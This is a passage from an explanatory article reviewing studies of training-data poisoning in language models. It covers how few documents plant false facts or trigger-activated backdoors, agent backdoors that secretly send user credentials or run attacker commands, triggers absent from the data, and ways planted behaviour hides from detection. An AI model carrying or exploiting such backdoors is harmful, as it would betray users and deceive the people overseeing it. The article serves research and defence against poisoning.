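Those models are now old, and newer ones recall much more about rare topics. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to niches with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references existed. On a scale from 0 to 1, quality rose by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in the literature on a topic. In three of the four model families they fitted, it rose by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in model size. By that rough comparison, making a model ten times larger improves its recall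 as much as several hundred times more literature would. But a larger model should also learn a rare false claim more readily, and its size doesn't change which answer more documents support.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model has stored from what it can recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, the researchers gave a model the original text leading up to a fact, then had it either complete the text or answer a question. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions without the text. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the unpopular ones. Letting the model reason before it answered recovered more of the rare facts than of the popular ones, which narrowed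 the gap.

When a rare fact is on Wikipedia, the correct answer is usually in the model's weights but harder to recall. A false claim worded the way people ask the question might therefore be easier for the model to recall than a true one mentioned in passing in an article. This is a guess, because Calderon and colleagues planted no false claims. We can also learn little from their results about subjects without a Wikipedia page.

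### Can a model learn a rare falsehood?

With only 25 documents on a question, a model might learn neither answer. If they were spread evenly over a training run of ten trillion tokens, one of the 20 false documents would appear every 500 billion tokens and one of the five correct ones every two trillion. Chang and colleagues estimated that the gain from an exposure disappears after roughly 90 to 760 billion tokens. If the figure is near the top of that range, the model would still retain something from one false document when it reached the next, but nothing from the previous correct one. The false answer's advantage would then exceed four to one. If the figure is near the bottom, neither answer would build up and the model would have to guess.

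*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* seems to favour the second possibility. It continued training three models on updated Wikipedia articles about 100 people and places, and split its analysis evenly between well-known and obscure ones. An entity counted as learned when a model scored at least 60% on questions about it. The models learned and then forgot many of the well-known entities, while no model ever reached 60% on several of the obscure ones. The paper concludes that a model needs prior exposure to a subject before it can learn new facts about it.

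However, the difference is smaller in the same paper's average scores. At the best checkpoint, recall had risen by 7 points on well-known entities and 9 on obscure ones in OLMo, by 12 and 11 in the smaller Llama model, and by 3 on both in the larger one. The obscure entities started 16 points lower in all three models, so an equal gain took fewer of them past 60%. Measured in points, a false document about an obscure subject may therefore have about as much effect as one about a famous subject, even if the model still answers most questions about the obscure subject badly.

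### Altering facts about Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor

Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, compared ten pairs of topics, each with a well-known and an obscure topic from the same field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They used Google searches and Wikipedia page views to decide which topics were obscure, so the labels reflect public interest and only roughly track the number of training documents.

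For each topic, the researchers collected accurate articles and changed one fact the same way throughout. One version changed Nvidia's founding year from 1993 to 1990, another moved its headquarters from Santa Clara to Sacramento, and a third replaced Jensen Huang with Lisa Su as a founder. The researchers turned the altered articles into questions and answers, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them, and then asked the model about the altered fact many times.

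After 200 altered samples, the share of wrong answers rose by 34.9 percentage points on well-known topics and by 53.6 points on obscure ones. These increases count every wrong answer, so they don't show how often the model gave the planted one. The abstract's figure of 54.6% appears to be the relative gap between the two increases rather than a rise in errors. Obscure topics needed about 40% fewer altered samples for the same damage. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, going from 68.3 to 67.6.

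A rise of 34.9 points is large for a company as well known as Nvidia, but the correct pages about it appeared only in pretraining. During fine-tuning, all the text about its founding year gave the wrong year. In the balance formula, $F$ was 200 and $C$ was 0 for both Nvidia and Lattice, and enough training would take both to 100%. The gap between them must therefore come from what the model had learned in pretraining. The experiment shows that a model loses well-established knowledge more slowly, and this protection is separate from having correct documents outnumber false ones during training.

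Peng and colleagues also mixed the altered samples with clean text, at clean-to-altered ratios of 49:1 and 99:1, to imitate realistic conditions. The obscure topics still suffered more. The clean text came from WikiText, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, and was unrelated to the altered facts, so it diluted the false samples without contradicting them. Dilution did reduce the damage. At 99:1, the charts' scales end at 20 points for well-known topics and 35 for obscure ones. That fits Chang and colleagues' finding that unrelated text makes recently learned facts fade. To test the effect of contradiction, Peng and colleagues would have needed to include correct statements about Nvidia's founding.

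People also had trouble telling authentic facts from altered ones. In a separate test, 200 participants were right only 44% of the time, though they were about 20% more accurate on well-known topics. Readers are therefore less likely to notice an error about Lattice and publish a correction, so the number of correct documents would stay low.

### Consistent errors and weaker models

The gap between the two kinds of topic persisted when Peng and colleagues changed the model or the type of error. The table shows the percentage by which the rise in wrong answers after 200 altered samples was larger in the small model than in a large one. For example, if errors rose by 20 points in a large model, an entry of 50% would mean they rose by 30 points in the small one.

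| Comparison | Well-known topics | Obscure topics |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, compared with larger ones | 37.2% | 63.6% |
| Compressed models, compared with the originals | 17.6% | 25.5% |
| One consistent error, compared with random errors in several places | 32.8% | 65.4% |
| One consistent error, compared with the same error plus random ones | 25.4% | 53.3% |

The size comparison used Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (7 and 72 billion). The compressed models were made by *pruning*, which removes parts of a network, or *distillation*, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. On obscure topics, it took about 30% fewer altered samples to damage one of these models, Minitron-8B, as much as the model it was compressed from.

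The last two rows come from the tests with 99:1 dilution. Peng and colleagues explain them by looking at how each sample changes the weights. If $k$ represents the subject in the model's internal coding and $v$ the false answer, a training step of size $\gamma$ changes the weights $W$ by

$$\delta W = \gamma\,(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}$$

Samples with the same false answer all push $W$ in the same direction, so their effects add up. Random errors push it in different directions and largely cancel, which has much the same result as vote splitting. The comparison may somewhat overstate the effect of consistency, because a text with random errors in several places can leave the tested fact correct.

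### Why did the well-known topics hold up better?

Peng and colleagues propose two reasons, which could both be true. The *redundancy hypothesis* holds that a model trained often on a subject stores facts about it in several places, so fine-tuning can damage some copies and leave others intact. The *association hypothesis* holds that a well-known subject has strong links to related ones, as Nvidia does to graphics cards and gaming, and these links help the model find the right answer even when part of its memory is damaged.

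The results for smaller and compressed models fit the redundancy hypothesis, since those models have less room for spare copies of a fact. But nobody counted the copies, so other explanations are possible. A small model may have learned the facts less well to begin with, as the results of Smith and colleagues would suggest, and the same fine-tuning may disturb it more.

A simpler explanation is that the model was more certain about Nvidia. With two possible answers, the correct one leads by a score of

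$$s_C - s_F = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. If the model gives the correct year 99.9% of the time, fine-tuning has to overcome a lead of 6.9. If the model gives it 60% of the time, the lead is 0.4, and a much smaller push reverses it. No spare copies are needed. One could separate the two explanations by choosing a well-known fact and an obscure one that a model answers with equal confidence before fine-tuning. The tests by Peng and colleagues don't do this.

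To test the association hypothesis, they altered facts about related subjects together. Altering facts about both Nvidia and its competitor AMD raised the error rate on the main topic by 26% more, in relative terms, than altering facts about Nvidia alone. Adding altered facts about an unrelated subject, such as pandas, had much less effect. Attacking related subjects together gave no such advantage for obscure topics, as one would expect if those topics have few links to others.

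The links that are supposed to protect famous subjects also spread errors between them. When errors about Nvidia had risen by about 42 points, errors about AMD had risen by about 15, although no altered sample concerned AMD. When the target was an obscure topic, errors about its neighbours rose by less than 7.5 points, even when errors about the target itself rose by about 65. These tests are decent evidence that the links exist, but weaker evidence that the links are why Nvidia held up better than Lattice.

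Peng and colleagues also compared *attention patterns* in Llama-3.1-8B. These patterns record how strongly the model draws on each word when it processes another. In eight of ten cases, the well-known topic's pattern resembled that of a related well-known topic more closely than the obscure topic's pattern did. But the sentences shared words such as "computing" and "AI", and similar attention in them falls far short of showing how a model stores a founding year. The researchers write that they have identified necessary but not sufficient conditions for the two mechanisms.

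### Subjects that do not exist

The extreme case is a made-up subject. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented *bixonimania*, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it. The preprints contained many clues that they were fake, including a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser" and acknowledgements thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one stated that it was made up.

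By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Little text contradicted either answer, because no genuine medical source had any reason to mention the word.

The chatbots answered differently when the question didn't contain the invented name. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she gave only the symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Sore, pink eyelids are a well-documented complaint, so the four documents that dominated the material on bixonimania were a small minority of the material on its symptoms.

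A peer-reviewed paper then added to the false documents by citing one of the preprints and describing bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this paper made the chatbots treat the disease as more credible. News reports and a Wikipedia page now describe it as a hoax, so accurate information about it is less scarce than it was.

Osmanovic Thunström presents the case as showing how training data shape a model, but it is weak evidence about stored knowledge. The chatbots gave their answers at most a few months after the first posts, which is very little time for new pages to pass through a crawl, filtering and training. The chatbots more likely found the pages by web search, where it is enough for one page to reach the prompt.

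An accidental case is better evidence that an invented term can enter the weights. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s, where a scanning error had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers on Google Scholar.

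Snoswell and colleagues had models continue passages from the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, but GPT-3 may also have memorised more because it was much larger than its predecessors.

Continuing an original passage resembles the storage test of Calderon and colleagues, so it shows that the phrase is in the weights. It doesn't show that the models would recommend vegetative electron microscopy to someone who asked how to examine a cell, a question for which there is a great deal of text about real techniques. Filtering every page that contains the phrase out of future training data would also remove the articles that explain the mistake, which may be the only correct documents about a term this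 rare.

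## Why does a trigger phrase escape the protection?

A rare term such as "vegetative electron microscopy" can eventually appear in correct documents, because people write articles explaining the mistake. A trigger phrase is harder to counter this way, because hardly anyone except the attacker writes it. If 250 planted documents follow such a phrase with gibberish, the model has no clean documents from which to learn what should come next. $C$ is then zero, so the balance formula gives the planted behaviour a probability of 100%.

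Adding more web text doesn't dilute the effect of a trigger phrase, because the number of clean pages that contain the trigger stays at zero. By contrast, when a developer doubles the amount of web text, the number of pages that give 1975 as Microsoft's founding year roughly doubles too, so a fixed number of false pages about the date is more heavily outnumbered.

But the formula would also give 100% for a single planted document, and real models usually need many exposures to learn anything. Only experiments can show how many they need and whether that number grows with the corpus.

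### 250 documents in 72 models

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published what Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the work, called the largest poisoning investigation to date. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

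To see whether a model had learned the behaviour, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and measured the *perplexity* of the output. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. They treated a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 250 documents, models of every size passed that mark easily:

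| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents | Approximate rise in perplexity after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. In the smallest training set, those documents made up about 0.0028% of the tokens, 17 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model. If the share of poisoned tokens decided the outcome, the attack should have succeeded with the smallest training set and failed on the 13-billion-parameter model. This is strong evidence against the claim that a larger corpus dilutes every attack.

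### Why did more clean text make so little difference?

Each poisoned document could build on the previous one because the documents appeared close together in training. Chang and colleagues found that training on unrelated text makes a model forget, which could weaken the effect of poisoned documents even without competing ones. But they estimated that the gain from an exposure takes 90 to 760 billion tokens to disappear, and a poisoned document came up about once every billion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter run and once every 48 million in the 600-million-parameter run. Over ten trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 40 billion tokens apart, much closer to the 90 billion at which the gain might be gone. Nobody has published a test at that scale, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern will hold.

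Model size may also have hidden some dilution. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples. In their main runs, the larger models also had more clean text, so the two effects could have partly cancelled out. The charts give this some support, since the 600-million-parameter models began to produce gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents and the two largest after about 100 to 125.

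The extra runs help separate the effects because they varied the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size the same. The backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents, so any dilution of their effect by clean text must have been small over that range. If that holds for larger models, attacks get easier as models grow, since an attacker needs no more documents and a bigger training set offers more places to put them.

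Some evidence points the other way. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, including planted passages such as biographies and extracts from books. They found that how well a model memorises a passage depends on how often it appears relative to the size of the corpus. For example, a password that appears once is memorised better in a smaller corpus. They recommend protecting sensitive data by diluting it in a larger corpus.

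The two results may be compatible. A password that appears once has no later copy to reinforce it, and in a larger corpus more training usually follows it. With 250 documents, each one reinforced what the model had learned from the earlier ones. If this explanation is right, a large enough corpus would weaken a backdoor too, once the backdoor documents were too far apart.

### Other behaviours and similar triggers

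Souly and colleagues also tested a more specific behaviour than producing gibberish. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. The poisoning rate varied from 0.1% to 5%, but runs had similar success after the same number of poisoned samples. However, the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell in the same training batch. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and samples in the same batch share an update.

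In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. An equation that they fitted to the fine-tuning results has the required number growing as

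$$\log \log n$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset. This is so slow that a hundredfold increase hardly matters. They caution that many other equations would fit the same results. The number also depends on how large each training step is: in one set of runs it rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers made the steps smaller. So "near-constant" means that the number barely changes with the size of the corpus. It doesn't mean that 250 is the right number for every model and behaviour.

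A backdoor stays hidden only if ordinary prompts, including those that resemble the trigger, don't set it off. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused 93% of those that contained a similar phrase and all of those that contained neither. The poisoned Pythia models sometimes switched languages after a similar phrase, but this largely stopped after further training on clean data. One of them scored about the same as the original model on standard benchmarks, which don't contain the trigger.

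Clean training also weakened the backdoor itself, though more slowly. In Pythia, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of further training steps, much as the gains from invented facts faded in Chang and colleagues' experiment. The speed of the decline varied with how the poisoned samples had been mixed in, and the researchers could not identify why. In Llama, 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples brought the success rate close to zero.

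It took far less text to weaken the backdoor when that text contradicted the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues wrote examples in which a German question received an English answer, and 100 of these cut the success rate of the GPT-3.5 backdoor to below 30%. Similar training in Pythia reduced the rate to almost nothing. The examples didn't contain the trigger, so competing text can apparently work by discouraging the behaviour. The researchers knew what they had planted, but a developer who suspects a backdoor without knowing what it does would have trouble writing the right examples.

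### Do harder behaviours need more documents?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that they do. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to work as an agent, a system that uses software tools on a person's behalf. They meant the agent to do the requested work but also secretly send the user's credentials to an outsider when the date in its instructions was 2026. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

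As in the earlier study, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But models never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and commonly learned it only from about 1,000. Near that boundary, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with identical data and almost identical training loss ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

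The second study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), returned to pretraining. It trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. With 250 poisoned documents, no prompt succeeded at any model size. With 2,500, the highest success rate was 1.4%.

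With 50,000 documents and a trigger that doesn't occur in ordinary text, the success rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Under a strict constant-count rule, the three rates would be similar. But each came from a single run, so the differences may be noise. Three runs of the largest model with about ten times as many documents gave rates ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%.

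These figures aren't directly comparable with the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, because Hu and colleagues measured success after several rounds of clean fine-tuning, during which some models may have lost a behaviour they had learned. Even so, the result shows that 250 documents won't always be enough to plant a behaviour in a finished system.

The same study tests the effect of model size more cleanly. In its main runs, models of three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poisoning rate of 0.1%, so size alone made the difference. When the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, the attack's success rate after all the fine-tuning was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' point that larger models need fewer examples.

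### When clean text strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean text to the training data can even help an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to always answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model, without the German instruction, on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

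Their explanation is that the 5,000 lists on their own leave two possibilities open. The German influence could belong to the task of continuing number lists or to the name Michael. Clean lists for other people rule out the task, which leaves the name. They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the planted trait that appears after the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

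Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to change on the task and the trigger respectively, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$. With the paper's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and with $q = 1$, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% for the same 5,000 with 100,000 clean ones.

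As $n_c$ grows, the last term disappears and $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on the amount of clean text. This may partly explain the near-constant count, since almost every document in a pretraining corpus lacks the trigger and so provides contrast. But Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and they chose their constants for illustration instead of measuring them in a language model.

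Not all clean text had this effect. The German rate stayed at 0% when general instructions replaced the number lists. The model also needed about 500 poisoned examples, even with 100,000 clean ones. In the *SilentCall* experiment, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. When poisoned examples were in the majority, this was true of only 7 of 27, and the others would be much easier to notice.

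Clean data can also weaken a backdoor, so the count rule has exceptions in later training as well. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of preference data, which developers use to teach a model which of two replies is better. Poisoning less than about 5% of that data failed to create a universal backdoor.

### From a common question to a unique string

A question about Microsoft's founding and a made-up trigger are two ends of a range. Moving from one to the other, less and less clean text competes with the planted documents:

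| What the prompt contains | Clean text that competes | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| A common question | Many documents with the correct answer | Pretraining on false claims, but without a known number of correct documents |
| The same question in an unusual wording | The same documents, if the model connects the two wordings | No direct test with counted documents |
| A rare name | A few documents | Fine-tuning on altered facts about obscure companies and other topics |
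| An ordinary string, such as a date or first name | Plenty of text with the string, but little about the planted behaviour | Fine-tuning with a date and a first name; pretraining with file paths |
| A unique string | Almost none | Pretraining of models with up to 13 billion parameters |

The most direct test of how common a trigger can be is *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), which planted backdoors in a model that predicts DNA sequences the way a language model predicts text. Of its three triggers, the two that were rare in the clean data or absent from it worked. The other, which contained the third most common token in the training set, failed. The paper compares this to choosing "the" as a trigger in English, because the model has seen so much ordinary text showing what usually follows it. The balance formula predicts this failure when $C$ is large, but three triggers in a DNA model are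 weak evidence about chatbots.

Ordinary strings can still work as triggers if clean text contains little about the planted behaviour. Many documents mention the name Michael, but a model can't learn from them which language to use when someone called Michael asks for a story. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, file paths were a far better trigger than a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text (92.7% against 10.5%). The prompts also differed, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that rarer triggers face less competition. Those with file paths asked for help setting up a computer, where downloading and running a script is a natural response. The rare string appeared next to an unrelated request, so the planted command was competing with the correct response to that request.

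An unusual wording is harder to place. Suppose 250 documents ask "In what year did the Redmond software giant open for business?" and answer 1972. Perhaps no clean document uses those words, but a model that knows which company is meant can still draw on the 10,000 pages that give 1975. If each of those pages counts for only a fraction $s$ of its usual weight under the new wording, the formula becomes

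$$p = \frac{F}{F + sC}$$

The false year has a probability of 2.4% with full transfer ($s = 1$), 20% when $s$ is 0.1, and 50% when $s$ is 0.025. When $s$ is 0, the wording is in effect a trigger. Nobody seems to have measured $s$ for questions of fact. It is probably high for simple paraphrases in a capable model, in which case an attacker would gain little from odd phrasing.

Such transfer can vary greatly between experiments with triggers. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text worked as well as those that had, but phrases resembling the trigger usually had no effect on Souly and colleagues' Llama model. Clarke and colleagues got an intermediate result when they trained a model on answers that cheat at a task, under an instruction to cheat. After training, that instruction produced misaligned answers 15.7% of the time. A similar instruction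 produced them 9.5% of the time, up from 5.0% before training.

A trigger may not have to appear in the training text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) optimised planted text so that a model learned a secret response to a secret prompt, although the training data contained neither. The planted text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They propose this as a way for a dataset's owner to prove that someone trained on it. A developer who searched the data for the secret prompt would find nothing. The balance formula can't describe this case because $F$ and $C$ are both zero.

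None of these results shows that 250 documents could change the founding year a model gives for Microsoft. The training data for Souly and colleagues' models contained no clean text that contradicted the gibberish, whereas the 10,000 correct pages would contradict a false year.

Someone could also combine the two cases by writing documents that give the wrong year only after a trigger. The correct pages would then offer less protection because none of them contains the trigger, but anyone who asked the question without the trigger should still get 1975. Souly and colleagues did not test such a backdoor, so it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to override a well-established answer.

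## Are false documents more powerful when they come late in training?

The 10,000 correct pages about Microsoft's founding push the model towards 1975 while it is still training on them. After pretraining ends, they affect the answer only through the advantage they already gave 1975 in the model's weights. If a developer then continues training on a batch of business news that always gives the founding year as 1972, nothing in that batch pushes the model back towards 1975.

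### What remains of the earlier pages

For a later stage of training, $F$ and $C$ in the balance formula count only the documents in that stage. If that stage has some false documents and no correct ones, the probability of 1972 approaches 100%, and the earlier documents affect only how long this takes.

In the two-answer model, each false page raises the score of 1972 by $\eta(1-p)$ and lowers the score of 1975 by the same amount, where $p$ is the current probability of 1972 and $\eta$ is the step size. If pretraining ended at the balance point for $F$ false and $C$ correct pages, the number of later false pages that would make the two years equally probable is about

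$$N = \frac{1}{2\eta}\left(\ln\frac{C}{F} + 1 - \frac{F}{C}\right)$$

With an arbitrary step size of 0.01, $N$, the number of late false pages needed, is about 233 after pretraining on 250 false and 10,000 correct pages, and about 465 after pretraining on 250 false and a million correct pages. A hundred times as many correct pages therefore only doubles the number of late false pages needed. Within pretraining, the same increase would have raised the number of false pages needed for a majority from 10,001 to 1,000,001.

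The figures are illustrative, because a real model stores many facts in the same weights, and developers often use smaller steps in later training. But the formula fits Peng and colleagues' experiment, in which well-known facts were damaged more slowly.

### When the new text contains both answers

Churina and colleagues continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 questions and nothing else. In each run, a fixed share of the texts gave a wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France, and the rest gave the right one. The researchers then sorted the models' replies into correct, false and unclear. Typically 25 to 35% were unclear. The last column below leaves those out, assuming that they made up 30%:

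| False share of the added text | False replies | False replies as a share of clear ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90–100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

The paper's abstract reports more than 55% for false shares of 50 to 100%, but the detailed results reach that figure only at a false share of 90%.

Among the clear replies, the proportion that were false roughly matched the proportion of false texts, so the original pretraining seems to have had little influence on the balance. But the match is rougher than it looks, because a model that always writes its most probable answer should switch abruptly when the false share passes 50%. Some of the gradual rise probably comes from averaging over questions that switched at different points.

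The training settings imply roughly 900 texts per question. When 10% of the texts were false, or about 90 false and 830 correct, few answers changed. When every text was false, preferences had visibly shifted after about 1,000 training steps, or about 77 texts per question. A similar number of false texts was therefore much more effective without correct ones. Preferences often held steady for a long time and then quickly reversed.

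Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found for well-known and obscure topics. Neither study explains the disagreement. Training on nothing but 52 questions is also unlike an ordinary update, and it did wider damage. The models' scores on a commonsense test fell sharply, and heavily trained models often produced repetitive fragments when asked to justify a false answer. A developer would probably notice this damage before releasing the model.

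### Does it help to mix in old text?

Developers can mix some of the original training text into a later stage, which is called *replay*. Replay should protect a fact if the replayed text mentions it. Suppose a developer replays a random 1% of the pretraining data alongside 20 false pages about Microsoft. The sample would contain about 100 of the 10,000 correct pages, and the balance formula would give the false year a probability of 17%. For a small company with five correct pages, the sample would probably contain none.

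Unrelated text offers much less protection. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* trained three small models on 40,000 documents that supported a false claim, then repeated the training with up to 80,000 samples of general web text mixed in. Acceptance of the false claims fell clearly in Llama 3.2 1B but much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. In the latter two, the web text did more to hide the false training than to reverse it. Without web text, a model's internal activity revealed the subject of the false documents even on unrelated text, and an automated investigator could usually identify that subject. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, the investigator no longer could.

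A much larger amount of unrelated text may do more, since Peng and colleagues saw less damage when there were 99 clean samples for every altered one. But unrelated text can also fail completely once the model has learned the false answer. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model that had learned false capitals for another 2,048 steps on text that left out the affected countries. Its answers began with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts before this extra training and on 146 after it. Training on the true capitals did suppress the false answers.

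### How many late documents does it take?

*Believe It or Not* fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a single false claim, each about 500 tokens long. The model typically began to accept the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, even though the training also included an equal number of ordinary web pages. Preferences in Churina and colleagues' models began to shift at far fewer, 77 texts per question. Their largest model was a tenth of the size, and their test was easier because they looked for the first movement between two short answers, while *Believe It or Not* tested free answers about a detailed false story.

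*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* placed a statement of the false fact before each training document. It then put 80 *other* false facts in the prompt and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt. The rates of 0.28 with 100 documents per fact and 0.32 with 500 therefore measure how readily a model adopts a claim it is given. They don't measure how many documents it takes to store one of the 40 trained facts, so they are not evidence that far fewer documents are enough. The paper's text also gives a rate of 0.08 for one document, but its table gives 0.08 for the untrained model and 0.21 for one document.

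Fewer documents can have a clear effect when a model has no firm answer to begin with. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a project page, describes continued pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. After training on 6,400 documents of scripted Chinese state media, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in roughly 80% of comparisons on Chinese-language prompts about China. General web text also made the answers more favourable, though by less, so the propaganda accounts for only part of this shift. The test also measured tone, and an answer can be more flattering about a leader without containing a false statement.

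The Facebook posts about Australia's bushfires had an effect in much smaller quantities. Tian and Rizoiu placed 100 short passages from them in 256,000 tokens of training text. The passages made up about 4,500 tokens, or 1.76% of the text. This was enough for the model to present arson arrests as fact in 15 of its 36 answers. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, yet they produced 13 of those 15 false accounts. The false accounts numbered 2, 5 and 8 across the three training runs. The model also seems to have known little about the subject. When asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, it never gave the correct figure of 24 by the end of training, even after training on the corrected posts.

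### Which false claims hold up under pressure?

A model might repeat a false claim when asked directly but abandon it when someone objects. *Believe It or Not* calls this difference *belief depth* and measures it by whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles its activity for true statements. The paper tested 24 false claims of four kinds: claims about events after the model's training data ended, false versions of earlier events, technical falsehoods such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and flagrant falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

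Models usually held on to the implanted claims, except the flagrant ones. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when asked to write software for a smart oven. Models accepted the claims only slightly less when told that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles. They also still accepted most of the claims after a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B, at least up to 1,200 tokens. The model sometimes recalled that 350°F was the usual advice and still chose 450°F.

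Flagrantly false claims were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. The correct answer was evidently still in the weights, and the wording of the request determined which answer the model used.

The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training, which explained about 60% of the variation on most tests. This fits the formula for $N$, where a larger initial lead for the correct answer takes more false pages to reverse. It also suggests that a founding date off by only a year or two would be easier to implant than one in the Middle Ages.

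A simple classifier, trained to separate true from false statements by the model's internal activity, labelled most of the implanted claims true. A stricter version, trained on other implanted claims, both true and false, picked out most of the false ones. It missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even where it succeeded, it may have detected something other than disbelief, because the artificial documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

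### How long do invented facts last?

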